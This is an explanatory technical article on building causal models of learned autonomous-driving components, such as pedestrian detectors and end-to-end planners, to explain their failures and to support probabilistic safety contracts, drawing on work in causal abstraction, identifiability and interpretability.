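# Learning causal models of learned driving components for explanation and verification

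## Learned driving components, causal models and contracts

A learned driving component is a part of an automated driving system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images and one that turns those images directly into steering commands. Such networks can have millions of parameters, and an engineer who inspects them one by one learns almost nothing about when the component will fail. A causal model is one smaller substitute that engineers could analyse. It consists of a short list of variables, such as weather, lighting and distance, and a description of how each one affects the component's output. Engineers could use the model to explain a particular failure and to obtain the probabilities needed for a safety proof of the whole vehicle.

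### The driving loop

Engineers have traditionally divided a driving system into stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian 22 metres ahead and slightly to the left. Prediction software estimates where the pedestrian will go next, the planner computes a path for the vehicle, and the controller converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. The vehicle's movement then changes the next camera image.

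That last step makes the system a feedback loop. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the vehicle may brake later, so the detector's later images are taken from closer up and at higher speed. An error rate measured on a fixed set of photographs therefore does not translate directly into a crash rate.

Almost any stage can use learned components. Perception nearly always does, because nobody knows how to write explicit rules for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. An end-to-end system merges several stages into one trained model. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 system in which a small network with 29 hidden units mapped a coarse camera image and laser range readings directly to a steering direction.

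Current end-to-end systems have more internal structure than a network that maps pixels directly to steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as end-to-end if the whole mapping from driving inputs to driving outputs is optimised for a final driving action or planned path. Under this definition, an end-to-end model can still have recognisable parts. UniAD, which Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point in the field, keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction but organises them all around the final plan. The intermediate outputs of these parts are useful for building a causal model because they offer far more places to attach variables than a network with nothing legible between pixels and steering.

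The industry has not settled on one design. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, while the robotaxi company Waymo says that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo's own design, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), combines a model trained end to end, which also outputs explicit objects and road elements, with a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory the model generates.

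### Why testing the whole vehicle is not enough

Measuring a driving system's safety by counting its crashes takes a great deal of driving, because serious crashes are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that developers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of injuries and deaths.

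The lower end of that range follows from a short calculation. If a vehicle causes deaths at a rate of $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-pn}$. To be 95% confident that the vehicle's rate is below the human one, a developer needs $e^{-pn} \le 0.05$ with $p$ set to the human rate, which the study took as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This gives $n \approx 3/p$, or about 275 million miles without a death, the figure cited in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article on the RAND work. A developer needs more miles to show that the system is somewhat better than human drivers, or if its vehicles have had one fatal crash.

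Fleets have since grown. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, also found a 68% lower crash rate overall. These results are substantial evidence about past driving but weaker evidence about the next software release. Waymo calls its figures retrospective and decides whether each release is safe enough through a separate safety case, a documented argument with supporting evidence. Its cities also get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash data nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. The mileage is still too small to assess fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*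 noted in September 2026.

Even with more miles of data, an engineer also cannot tell from a whole vehicle's crash count which component to change, or how replacing the pedestrian detector would affect the count. Inferring the vehicle's safety from a component's performance is no easier. Fränzle, in *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, describes a gap between the performance of a perception subsystem and the safety of the driving function that depends on it. A detector can miss many distant pedestrians without danger and then miss one nearby with terrible results.

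### Why verifying the network directly is hard

Formal verification is the alternative to testing. An engineer specifies a property, such as "the vehicle never enters a junction on red", and a program tries to prove mathematically that the system satisfies it for every possible input. This quickly becomes difficult when the loop contains a camera and a large neural network.

One obstacle to verification is the number of possible inputs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, consider a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible images, a number with more than four million digits. A camera on a road could produce hardly any of these images, but nobody has a formula that picks out the ones it could, which a proof about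 "all images of a wet crossing at dusk" would need.

The other difficulty is deciding what to prove. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues point out in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that developers usually train a network from labelled examples without any written requirements, formal or informal. An engineer can specify what a braking controller should do for each speed and distance, but developers train a network to detect pedestrians because nobody could specify the right output for each array of pixels. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can also change the label a network gives it.

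Verification does work on small networks. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu report results for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units that advises drones how to turn to avoid collisions. They searched for regions of the input space in which the output stays correct and proved 177 regions safe. For 52 of those, they ruled out only particular wrong outputs. Verification would still have to scale from five inputs to 1.8 million.

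### Contracts

When a system is too large to verify as a whole, engineers can try to verify it in parts using assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees whenever that assumption holds. Engineers check each component against its contract. They then show that the contracts fit together, so that one component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption, and conclude that the whole system has the desired property.

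Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu illustrate this with an emergency-braking system in which a neural network classifies traffic lights. The property to prove is that if the light is red, the vehicle stops within three seconds. They leave out the distance to the light to keep the example short. The contract for the brakes and vehicle together is that, assuming the network outputs "red", the vehicle stops within three seconds. The contract for the network is that, assuming the camera image shows a red light, the network outputs "red". Together, the two contracts imply the property, so nobody has to analyse pixels and brakes in one model.

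The weak half is the assumption about the network, because no real classifier outputs "red" for every image of a red light. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu narrow the assumption to regions around known training images in which a solver can prove that the label stays the same. For images outside those regions, a monitor in the vehicle has to trigger some fail-safe action. This keeps the logic strict, but the guarantee may cover only a small part of what the camera records on an actual road.

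A different response is to weaken the guarantee to a probability. A probabilistic contract for a pedestrian detector might assume daylight and a pedestrian within 30 metres, and guarantee that the detector misses the pedestrian in at most 1% of frames (an invented figure). Combining such contracts takes more care than combining strict ones, and someone must first establish that the 1% is right for the assumed conditions. The miss rate in a driving log depends on the mix of weather, light and traffic that the test vehicles met. If that mix or the system changes, the rate may change too, and engineers cannot tell from the log alone by how much. They also need to know what causes the misses.

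### Causal models, on a braking example

A small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Take a car that brakes to a stop, and four variables: rain, the friction $F$ between tyres and road, the speed $V$ at which braking begins, and the stopping distance $D$. A structural causal model consists of one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything left out. With made-up but plausible numbers:

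- rain is present or absent, by chance;
- $F$ is 0.8 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, plus noise;
- $V$ is 20 metres per second when it is dry and 15 when it rains, plus noise, because the planner slows down in rain;
- $D = V^2/(2gF)$ plus noise, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared.

The causal graph for these equations has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Arrows run from rain to friction and speed, and from friction and speed to stopping distance. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the missing arrows carry the information. An arrow only allows for a direct influence, which might be nil, whereas the lack of an arrow from rain to stopping distance definitely claims that rain lengthens the stop only through friction and speed.

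A causal Bayesian network keeps the graph but replaces the equations with probabilities. Each variable has a table (or a distribution) that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. Here, one table would give the probability of a short, medium or long stop for each combination of friction and speed. Each arrow represents a claim that one variable directly causes another. An ordinary Bayesian network looks the same, but its arrows only fix an order in which to multiply probabilities, and an analyst may reverse them.

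Rain is a confounder in this example because it affects both friction and speed, making them move together although neither affects the other. Ignoring noise, the car brakes from 20 metres per second on dry roads and stops after 25.5 metres. On wet roads it brakes from 15 metres per second and stops after 28.7 metres. The slower runs in the driving log therefore have longer stopping distances, and an analyst who looked only at speed and stopping distance might conclude that driving slowly makes the car take longer to stop.

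Intervening on speed solves this problem. It means setting the speed from outside, whatever the weather. Analysts write this as $\mathrm{do}(V = 15)$. In the model, we replace the equation for speed with $V = 15$ and leave every other equation unchanged, so rain no longer influences speed. On a dry road, the car now stops after 14.3 metres instead of 25.5, and driving slowly no longer appears harmful.

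A counterfactual concerns one particular occasion. Suppose that on a wet road, with friction at exactly 0.4, the car braked from 15 metres per second and needed 30 metres to stop. How far would it have needed from 10 metres per second? The equation gives 28.7 metres for the actual speed, so the noise term on that occasion must have been 1.3 metres. With the same noise and a speed of 10, the stopping distance is 12.8 plus 1.3, or 14.1 metres. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework most of this literature uses, arranges these kinds of question as a ladder, with association at the bottom, then intervention, then counterfactuals at the top.

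Many decisions safety engineers make are interventions. Koopmann and colleagues give the example of a rule that an automated vehicle shall not operate when precipitation reaches 10 millimetres per hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. To judge the rule, an engineer needs to know how much less often friction would fall to 0.4 or below if the vehicle followed it, which can't be determined from a correlation between weather and crashes.

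### Luminance, weather and missed detections

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) shows how someone trying to improve a learned detector can fall into the same trap. Its network has three variables. Luminance is an object's light intensity, which has three levels. Weather is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. Perception records whether a camera-based detector finds the object. Weather affects detection both directly and through luminance, which is mostly higher in sunshine.

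The middle columns below give the percentage of objects missed for each combination of luminance and weather, as Gansch and colleagues set them. The last two columns are calculated from their tables.

| Luminance | Sun | Rain | Snow | All weather, luminance observed | All weather, luminance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 8.20 | 5.75 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.27 | 5.10 |
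| High | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 4.76 | 5.85 |

The column for observed luminance shows that brighter objects are missed less often, and that the miss rate for bright objects is below the overall rate of 5.5%. But within each type of weather (sun, rain and snow), objects with high luminance are missed more often than those with medium luminance. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

It comes from the weights. Someone who picks out the bright objects from a log gets mostly sunny scenes: 82.5% sun, 15% rain and only 2.5% snow. The observed miss rate averages over that favourable mixture,

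$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{high}) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{high})\, P(\text{miss} \mid \text{high}, w) = 4.76\%,$$

where $w$ runs over the kinds of weather. Making an object brighter does not make the sun come out. If an engineer sets luminance to high, the weather keeps its usual proportions of 60, 30 and 10, and

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{high})) = \sum_w P(w)\, P(\text{miss} \mid \text{high}, w) = 5.85\%.$$

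The two formulas differ only in the weight they give each kind of weather, and this difference moves the result from below the overall rate to above it. The result for low luminance changes even more. The rate for dim objects in the log is very bad, at 8.2%, largely because so many of them are in the snow. Dimness that an engineer imposes in all weathers does much less harm.

Gansch and colleagues then design a safety measure from each reading, in the form of a pre-processing step that adjusts the brightness of camera images before they reach the detector. The step based on the correlation shifts images towards high brightness and raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. The step based on the interventions shifts images towards medium brightness. In the calculated version, it moves 10% of the dim images and 40% of the bright ones to medium, and the miss rate falls to 5.39%.

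These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any detector, and Gansch and colleagues name validation on data from a real system as future work. The differences are also small. But the example shows that, in principle, a complete and perfectly accurate log can still lead an engineer towards a change that makes the system worse. The calculation also depends on weather being in the model. If the log had left weather out, the engineer would have had only the column of observed rates, which does not reveal the problem.

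### From data to explanation and contract

In the proposal that combines these pieces, an engineer chooses a modest number of variables to describe the scene, the component's output and perhaps some of its intermediate results. The engineer collects their values from driving logs and simulation, then uses these data and expert knowledge to learn a causal graph and its probabilities or equations. With the resulting model, the engineer can explain a single failure by finding which change to the scene would have prevented it. The engineer can also calculate how often the component will fail under given operating conditions, write that figure into a probabilistic contract, and combine the contract with those of the planner, the controller and the vehicle in a proof about the whole loop. Gansch and colleagues cover some of the middle steps. They prefer to have experts draw the graph and to estimate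 the probabilities from data, and they leave causal discovery, the learning of the graph itself from data, for later. Other researchers have worked on the remaining steps, mostly in separate literatures, but nobody appears to have published the whole process for a single driving component.

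## Choosing the variables of the causal model

The variables were given in the luminance example, but a real pedestrian detector doesn't come with any. It takes an array of pixel values as input, computes thousands of internal numbers called activations in its layers, and outputs boxes with confidence scores. None of these numbers is the fog density or the distance to the pedestrian. Before drawing the arrows of a causal model, someone has to decide what its variables are and how to determine their values from the scene or the network.

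### Where variables can come from

An engineer can choose scene conditions as the variables, such as fog, distance and how much of the pedestrian a parked car hides. The causal model then treats the network as a closed box between those conditions and the output. Test engineers can set these conditions in a simulator and measure many of them on the road. Developers also use them to describe the operational design domain, the range of road, weather and traffic conditions in which the system should work. In *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that drawing causal graphs helped engineers jointly work out the operating context of a machine-learning component, and that the graphs could form part of its requirements. However, they studied industrial anomaly detection, and nobody has shown the same for a driving component.

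But the list contains only the variables its writers thought of. If a detector finds people more easily when they wear reflective strips and nobody lists clothing, the effect of clothing ends up in the noise term. If fog and reflective clothing are also more common in winter, the season becomes a hidden confounder, and fog looks less harmful to detection than it is.

The variables can also be concepts inside the network, which people name and illustrate with labelled examples. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma et al., 2026) does this with "left", "right" and "straight" for a simulated racing car. Systems like UniAD already produce some named quantities as intermediate outputs. But a concept belongs in a causal model of the component only if later layers use it. For example, some activations may track whether the road is wet without influencing the steering.

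An algorithm can also learn the variables, either from the component's activations or from how the component behaves when disturbed. This needs no list of concepts and might find a factor that nobody had considered. However, learned variables have no names, and a second run of the algorithm may return different variables.

### Causal abstraction

Whichever variables an engineer picks, the result is a simple model standing in for a detailed one. Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether the simple model is a faithful substitute. Let $L$ be the detailed model, with variables $X$ such as pixels, activations and output, and let $H$ be the simple model, with variables $Z$ such as fog and detection. A map $\tau$ converts each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. A second map $\omega$ converts each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the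 simple one. The simple model passes the test if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

$$\tau_{\#}\big(P_L^{(i)}\big) = P_H^{(\omega(i))}.$$

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and convert the resulting states with $\tau$; $\tau_{\#}$ stands for the distribution of those converted states. On the right, we convert the intervention first and then apply it in the simple model. Both routes must give the same probabilities. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues developed this condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) and call a map that meets it an exact transformation.

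In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern define a stricter form of abstraction called constructive abstraction. It divides the detailed model's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in the simple model, plus a group that the simple model ignores. Each variable in the simple model depends only on its own group. They reason that grouping variables makes sense only if those variables "work the same way" under the allowed interventions.

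A single variable can sometimes summarize many detailed ones. Temperature summarizes the motions of countless gas particles, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages of detailed variables can form an exact causal model in a suitable family of systems. Fog in a camera image is harder to summarize this way.

### One fog level, several images

Suppose we divide the pixels of an image into those that show a pedestrian and those that show the background. Let $x_1$ be how far fog has whitened the pedestrian, from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ how far it has whitened the background. We define the fog level as the average, $F = (x_1 + x_2)/2$. The detector depends more on the pedestrian's own pixels, and we give it the invented miss probability

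$$m = 0.05 + 0.8\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2.$$

Here are three ways to produce a fog level of 0.3.

| Where the fog lies | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $F$ | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even haze | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 32% |
| A bank in front of the pedestrian | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 53% |
| A bank in front of the background only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 11% |

In the simple model, all three rows are the same intervention, $\mathrm{do}(F = 0.3)$, so the right-hand side of the equation gives a single miss probability, while the left-hand side gives 32%, 53% or 11%, depending on the row. Whatever miss probability the engineer enters in the table for fog of 0.3, the equation fails for at least two of the three rows. More data won't help, because the problem is how $F$ is defined.

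In 2004, Spirtes and Scheines called such effects ambiguous. The ambiguity may be common. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses a similar model with averages of two variables, and argues that the effects of many everyday coarse variables depend so strongly on how someone changes them that even a weak consistency condition is hard to find.

Allowing fewer interventions can make the simple model exact. If the simulator produces only even haze, then $x_1 = x_2 = F$ and the miss probability is $0.05 + 0.9F$, as the simple model predicts. Rischel and Weichwald discuss a medical version in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021). Total cholesterol combines two kinds of lipoprotein, and the effect of changing the total may depend on which kind changed. If doctors prescribe only a few diets with comparable effects on both kinds, total cholesterol works better as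 a causal variable than it does when any diet is possible. A simulator with a single fog slider also restricts interventions, perhaps without its users noticing, and the resulting model supports no conclusion about fog banks.

Rischel and Weichwald require the modeller to state how each simple intervention happens in the detailed model, and they measure the error that remains. In the fog example, if the model must use one number for every layout, 32% minimises the worst-case error, which is 21 percentage points.

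An engineer could also give each layout a probability. If 80% of fog at this level is even haze, 15% lies in front of the pedestrian and 5% lies elsewhere, the miss probability under $\mathrm{do}(F = 0.3)$ is 34.1%. In a valley where those shares are 20%, 60% and 20%, it is 40.4%. The miss probability is now well defined, but it depends on the place as well as the detector. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) calls for an explicit distribution of this sort and points out a further ambiguity. An intervention on an average might set its parts directly and cut them off from their usual causes, or it might fix only the average while, in our case, the terrain still influences where the fog lies. These two interventions can give different results.

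A more radical solution is to redefine the variable. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds coarse variables from causal classes, which are groups of detailed states that have the same effect. An intervention on such a variable is therefore unambiguous, whichever state in the class it produces. In our example, the variable would be $F' = (8x_1 + x_2)/9$, and the miss probability would be $0.05 + 0.9F'$ wherever the fog lay. But $F'$ describes the detector as much as the weather. Weather stations don't report it, and an engineer who retrains the detector may need a new formula. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate variables is probably the better compromise here because both describe the scene, although the larger model needs more data.

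### Variables that data cannot pin down

Learning the variables from data would spare engineers these choices if the data determined the variables. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Variables learned from images alone are generally not identifiable.

To see why, suppose that fog $z_1$ and distance $z_2$ vary independently and that, after rescaling, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two mixtures,

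$$a = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The variables $a$ and $b$ are also independent and have the same normal distribution. Any program that draws an image from fog and distance can be rewritten to draw the same image from $a$ and $b$. The two programs produce the same images equally often, so we cannot tell from any number of images which pair is real. But the pairs differ under intervention, because setting $a$ changes fog and distance together.

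In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement means recovering the separate factors behind a set of images, and many researchers had been trying to do it without labels. The theorem shows that any two or more independent factors can be mixed all together in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Unsupervised methods can still find useful factors, but only if their built-in assumptions suit the data.

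Extra labels can restore identifiability. In the example, suppose some logs are labelled "motorway", and distance has a variance of 4 in them while fog still has a variance of 1. The mixtures $a$ and $b$ were uncorrelated in the city logs, but in the motorway logs their covariance is $(1 - 4)/2 = -1.5$, so an algorithm that requires the factors to be independent under every label can reject them. In 2020 Khemakhem and colleagues proved a result of this kind for iVAE, a neural network in which the factors can combine into an image in nonlinear ways. iVAE recovers each factor up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear rescaling, but only if the labels change the factors' distributions in enough different ways. With two factors whose means and variances both depend on the label, the theorem requires five labels.

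Later work on causal representation learning, the task of finding hidden causal variables and the relations between them, used interventions in place of labels. Squires and colleagues showed in 2023 that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the hidden causal model when both it and the mapping from hidden variables to observed data are linear. If any variable lacks an intervention, distinct models can fit the data equally well.

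A driving simulator can supply both labels and interventions, because test engineers choose the weather and traffic for each run. But the information that makes the learned variables identifiable then comes largely from people who decided beforehand which scene conditions to vary. Even if a model correctly recovers fog from images, that doesn't establish that a particular detector responds to fog.

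### Many causal models for one network

Engineers can set any activation in a trained network to any value and rerun the rest of the network. Research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by finding simpler algorithms in their internal workings, suggests that even this much control does not settle which causal model the network implements.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The team removed parts of the network in every possible way and found 85 circuits, or subnetworks, that still computed the function perfectly. A circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which gives 45,543 explanations of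 the same network.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. They tested the candidate neurons with interchange interventions, in which they ran the network on two inputs, copied the activations that supposedly represent a variable from one run into the other, and compared the output with what the algorithm would give after the same swap. They found 159 mappings between neurons and algorithm steps that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the maps between a given detailed model and a given simple one are not unique.

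When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that started from algorithms. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, though this effect levelled off after four functions. They couldn't run the full search on large networks, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

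Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. For a driving component, this reasoning holds as long as the engineer uses the causal model only for interventions on which it has been tested successfully. Two models that match on every tested intervention can still differ on a new one, and a safety argument often concerns untested conditions.

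The problem becomes more severe when a variable is allowed to spread across many neurons. Analysts then use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and they perform the swaps in those coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

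- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for digital images;
- every layer preserves all the information in the input;
- some setting of each layer's activations can produce each output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, using language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task in which the model must work out who receives an object from whom. A flexible alignment map matched a simple algorithm perfectly to networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so the algorithm came from the map. Encouragingly, the map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. An engineer who fits such a map to a driving network should therefore test it on roads and objects not used in the fitting.

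Many analysts restrict the map to linear functions, so the theorem no longer applies. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the danger remains. Their argument carries over to a small driving example. Suppose one activation $g$ is $+1$ in tunnels and $-1$ on open roads, and no later layer uses it. Another activation $n$ makes the car brake when it is positive, and it equals $-0.5$ in all the test images. An analyst rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees and swaps the coordinate proportional to $g + n$ between images. Swapping from a tunnel image into an open-road image raises both activations by 1, so $n$ becomes $+0.5$ and the car brakes. The reverse swap lowers $n$ to $-1.5$, and the car does not brake. In swaps between the two kinds of scene, the network behaves exactly as if tunnels caused braking, although it never uses $g$.

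The same thing happened in real language models. Sutter, Yao and their co-authors invented a nonsensical grammar rule, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one, and found a linear map under which a model appeared to follow it. They also examined two-digit addition, where researchers had plausibly expected a model to represent the carried 1. A linear map seemed to locate this variable, but deleting the two dimensions it found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly used them, but not proof, since networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Deletion is still a useful extra check, because a swap shows only that activations can change the output, and an engineer needs to know whether the network ordinarily uses them.

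None of these studies examined a driving network, but they suggest that a high score on interchange interventions is not enough reason to include an internal variable in a safety argument.

### Learning one cause from a policy's behaviour

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) learns a variable from behaviour rather than from activations. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding good results. The method adds a small random number $\delta A_t$ to each action $A_t$ of a trained policy before the environment receives it. In a car, this would mean slightly changing the steering angle at every time step. The altered action affects the next state, the policy reacts to that state, and the consequences accumulate in the total reward $Y$. Because the experimenter draws the changes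 at random, nothing in the environment can confound their effect on $Y$.

The detailed model contains every state, action and reward in an episode. The simple model has only two variables, the total reward $Y$ and a single learned cause $Z$, with

$$Y = \alpha Z + W_0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $Z$ and the noise $W_0$ are independent and normally distributed. The map $\tau_1$ computes $Z$ from all the states and actions, and $\omega_1$ converts the whole sequence of nudges into one shift of $Z$. Training adjusts both maps and the simple model until the two sides of the abstraction equation agree as closely as possible, on average over the nudges.

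The basic training objective compares only means, variances and covariances, so a very flexible map could satisfy it even if $Z$ had a strangely shaped distribution. Kekić and colleagues therefore add a penalty when that distribution departs from normal. In tests on artificial data, the penalty helped most when the nudges were weak compared with the system's own noise.

To keep $Z$ readable, the method defines it as a sum of separate contributions, one from each variable at each time step. Each contribution is a smooth curve over the variable's possible values. A person can plot the curves as a heat map and see, for instance, that a certain angle halfway through an episode is associated with high reward. The earlier, linear version of the method could show that an angle mattered at some moment, but not that an intermediate value was better than both extremes.

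#### What the uniqueness proof covers

Given the many explanations that fit a single network, uniqueness is the most interesting claim in the paper. Kekić and colleagues prove that $Z$ is unique, apart from its scale and zero point, under the following conditions:

- each state and action is a function of its causes plus noise, and this noise is independent of the noise in the rewards;
- the Fourier transform of the noise density is never zero, which is true of a normal distribution but not of a uniform one;
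- $Z$ has some effect on the reward, so $\alpha \neq 0$;
- the simple model matches the detailed one exactly for every possible shift of the states and actions.

The proof is short. Suppose two different maps both worked, and write the difference between their values of $Z$ as a function $d(u)$ of the noise $u$ in the states and actions. Both maps must give the same average reward under every shift $i$, so

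$$\int p(u - i)\, d(u)\, du = 0 \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $p$ is the noise density. This integral is a convolution, and the Fourier transform turns a convolution into a product. If the transform of $p$ is never zero, the transform of $d$ must be zero everywhere. Then $d$ itself is zero and the two maps are the same.

The proof depends mostly on the last condition, which is hard to meet. It requires shifts of every size in every state and action, but the reinforcement-learning experiments shifted only the actions, so the proof doesn't cover them. Kekić and colleagues also conjecture that if the shifts leave part of the range unexplored, infinitely many other maps can bring the basic training loss to zero. The result does not contradict the findings on non-uniqueness inside networks, because its unique answer depends on a very simple form of model and an unlimited supply of interventions.

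The theorem also does not guarantee that an exact match exists. A separate proof constructs one for a family of models with normally distributed noise, in which states and actions affect the rewards only through their deviations from the values predicted from their own causes. A driving reward would not usually have this form, since a car's safety depends on where it is and not just on how far its position differs from a prediction.

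#### The experiments

The team first tested the method on ten artificial systems from that family, each with nine possible causes and one target. The correct $Z$ was known, and the learned maps converged to it. Each system required ten million different interventions, with 1,024 samples per intervention.

They then studied two policies that swing a pendulum upright. For one of them, the learned $Z$ separated episodes that started at the bottom right and swung clockwise from those that started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. The clockwise episodes earned more reward, which was surprising because the task is symmetric and the starting positions were evenly distributed. Average rewards from the two starting areas confirmed this bias, which the linear version of the method missed. For the other policy, the map $\omega_1$ indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would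 help. The recorded motion showed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over on one side and then drove it through a full turn to get it back up.

The harder test was a simulated table-tennis robot with a four-jointed arm and eight air-powered muscles. The robot tended to earn high reward when it swung its arm back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, and low reward when it swung forward too early. The method also indicated that the robot had trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

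These checks give some reason to trust the patterns, even without a uniqueness proof that applies to the experiments. Still, $Z$ sums contributions from every variable and time step, and people chose the descriptions "clockwise" and "too early" by looking at heat maps. An engineer would have to define such a pattern separately and test it again before using it as a variable in a driving model.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The pendulum and table-tennis studies each used 100,000 sets of nudges with 100 episodes per set, and collecting the table-tennis data took about 3,400 processor-core hours. A driving simulator that renders camera images would probably need far more computation per episode. The method works well with continuous actions such as steering and braking, but its sum of separate curves is not suited to camera images. Kekić and colleagues suggest adding a step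 for policies with image inputs, such as segmentation, which divides an image into regions. The engineer would then have to decide which properties of those regions to measure.

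## Learning the graph and the mechanisms from logs and simulation

After choosing the variables, an engineer still needs the causal graph and the mechanisms, which are the equations or probability tables that relate each variable to its direct causes. Data can help with both, but how much depends on whether someone set the conditions or only recorded them.

### Sources of data

Driving logs contain images from real cameras, and a fleet collects huge numbers of them in normal operation, although someone still has to label the pedestrians. But nobody chooses the conditions in which logs are recorded. Snow tends to come with dim light and slower traffic, so it is hard to separate their effects. Engineers can't fix this by experimenting on the road because, as Howard and Kunze (2023) point out in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, that would be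 unsafe. Logs may also lack important variables. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, by Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, examines how camera settings such as exposure time affect neural networks, but public image collections usually omit those settings, sometimes for privacy reasons.

In a simulator, an engineer can change the fog and keep everything else the same, but running the tests takes computing time. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) reports that each simulated test of a complete driving system took about nine minutes, for a total of 676 hours over 4,457 tests.

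Engineers can also take the component out of the vehicle and query it directly. They give it a photograph, then the same photograph with some blur added, and compare the outputs. This takes much less computation than simulating a drive. Since a trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, any difference comes from the blur. But Giamattei and colleagues note that such tests can miss failures that arise only in the driving loop, where small errors accumulate.

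If engineers assign the conditions at random, nothing can confound their effects, so with enough runs engineers can compare the miss rates in fog and in clear weather. Causal discovery is useful mainly for logs and for variables that nobody set, such as a component's intermediate outputs.

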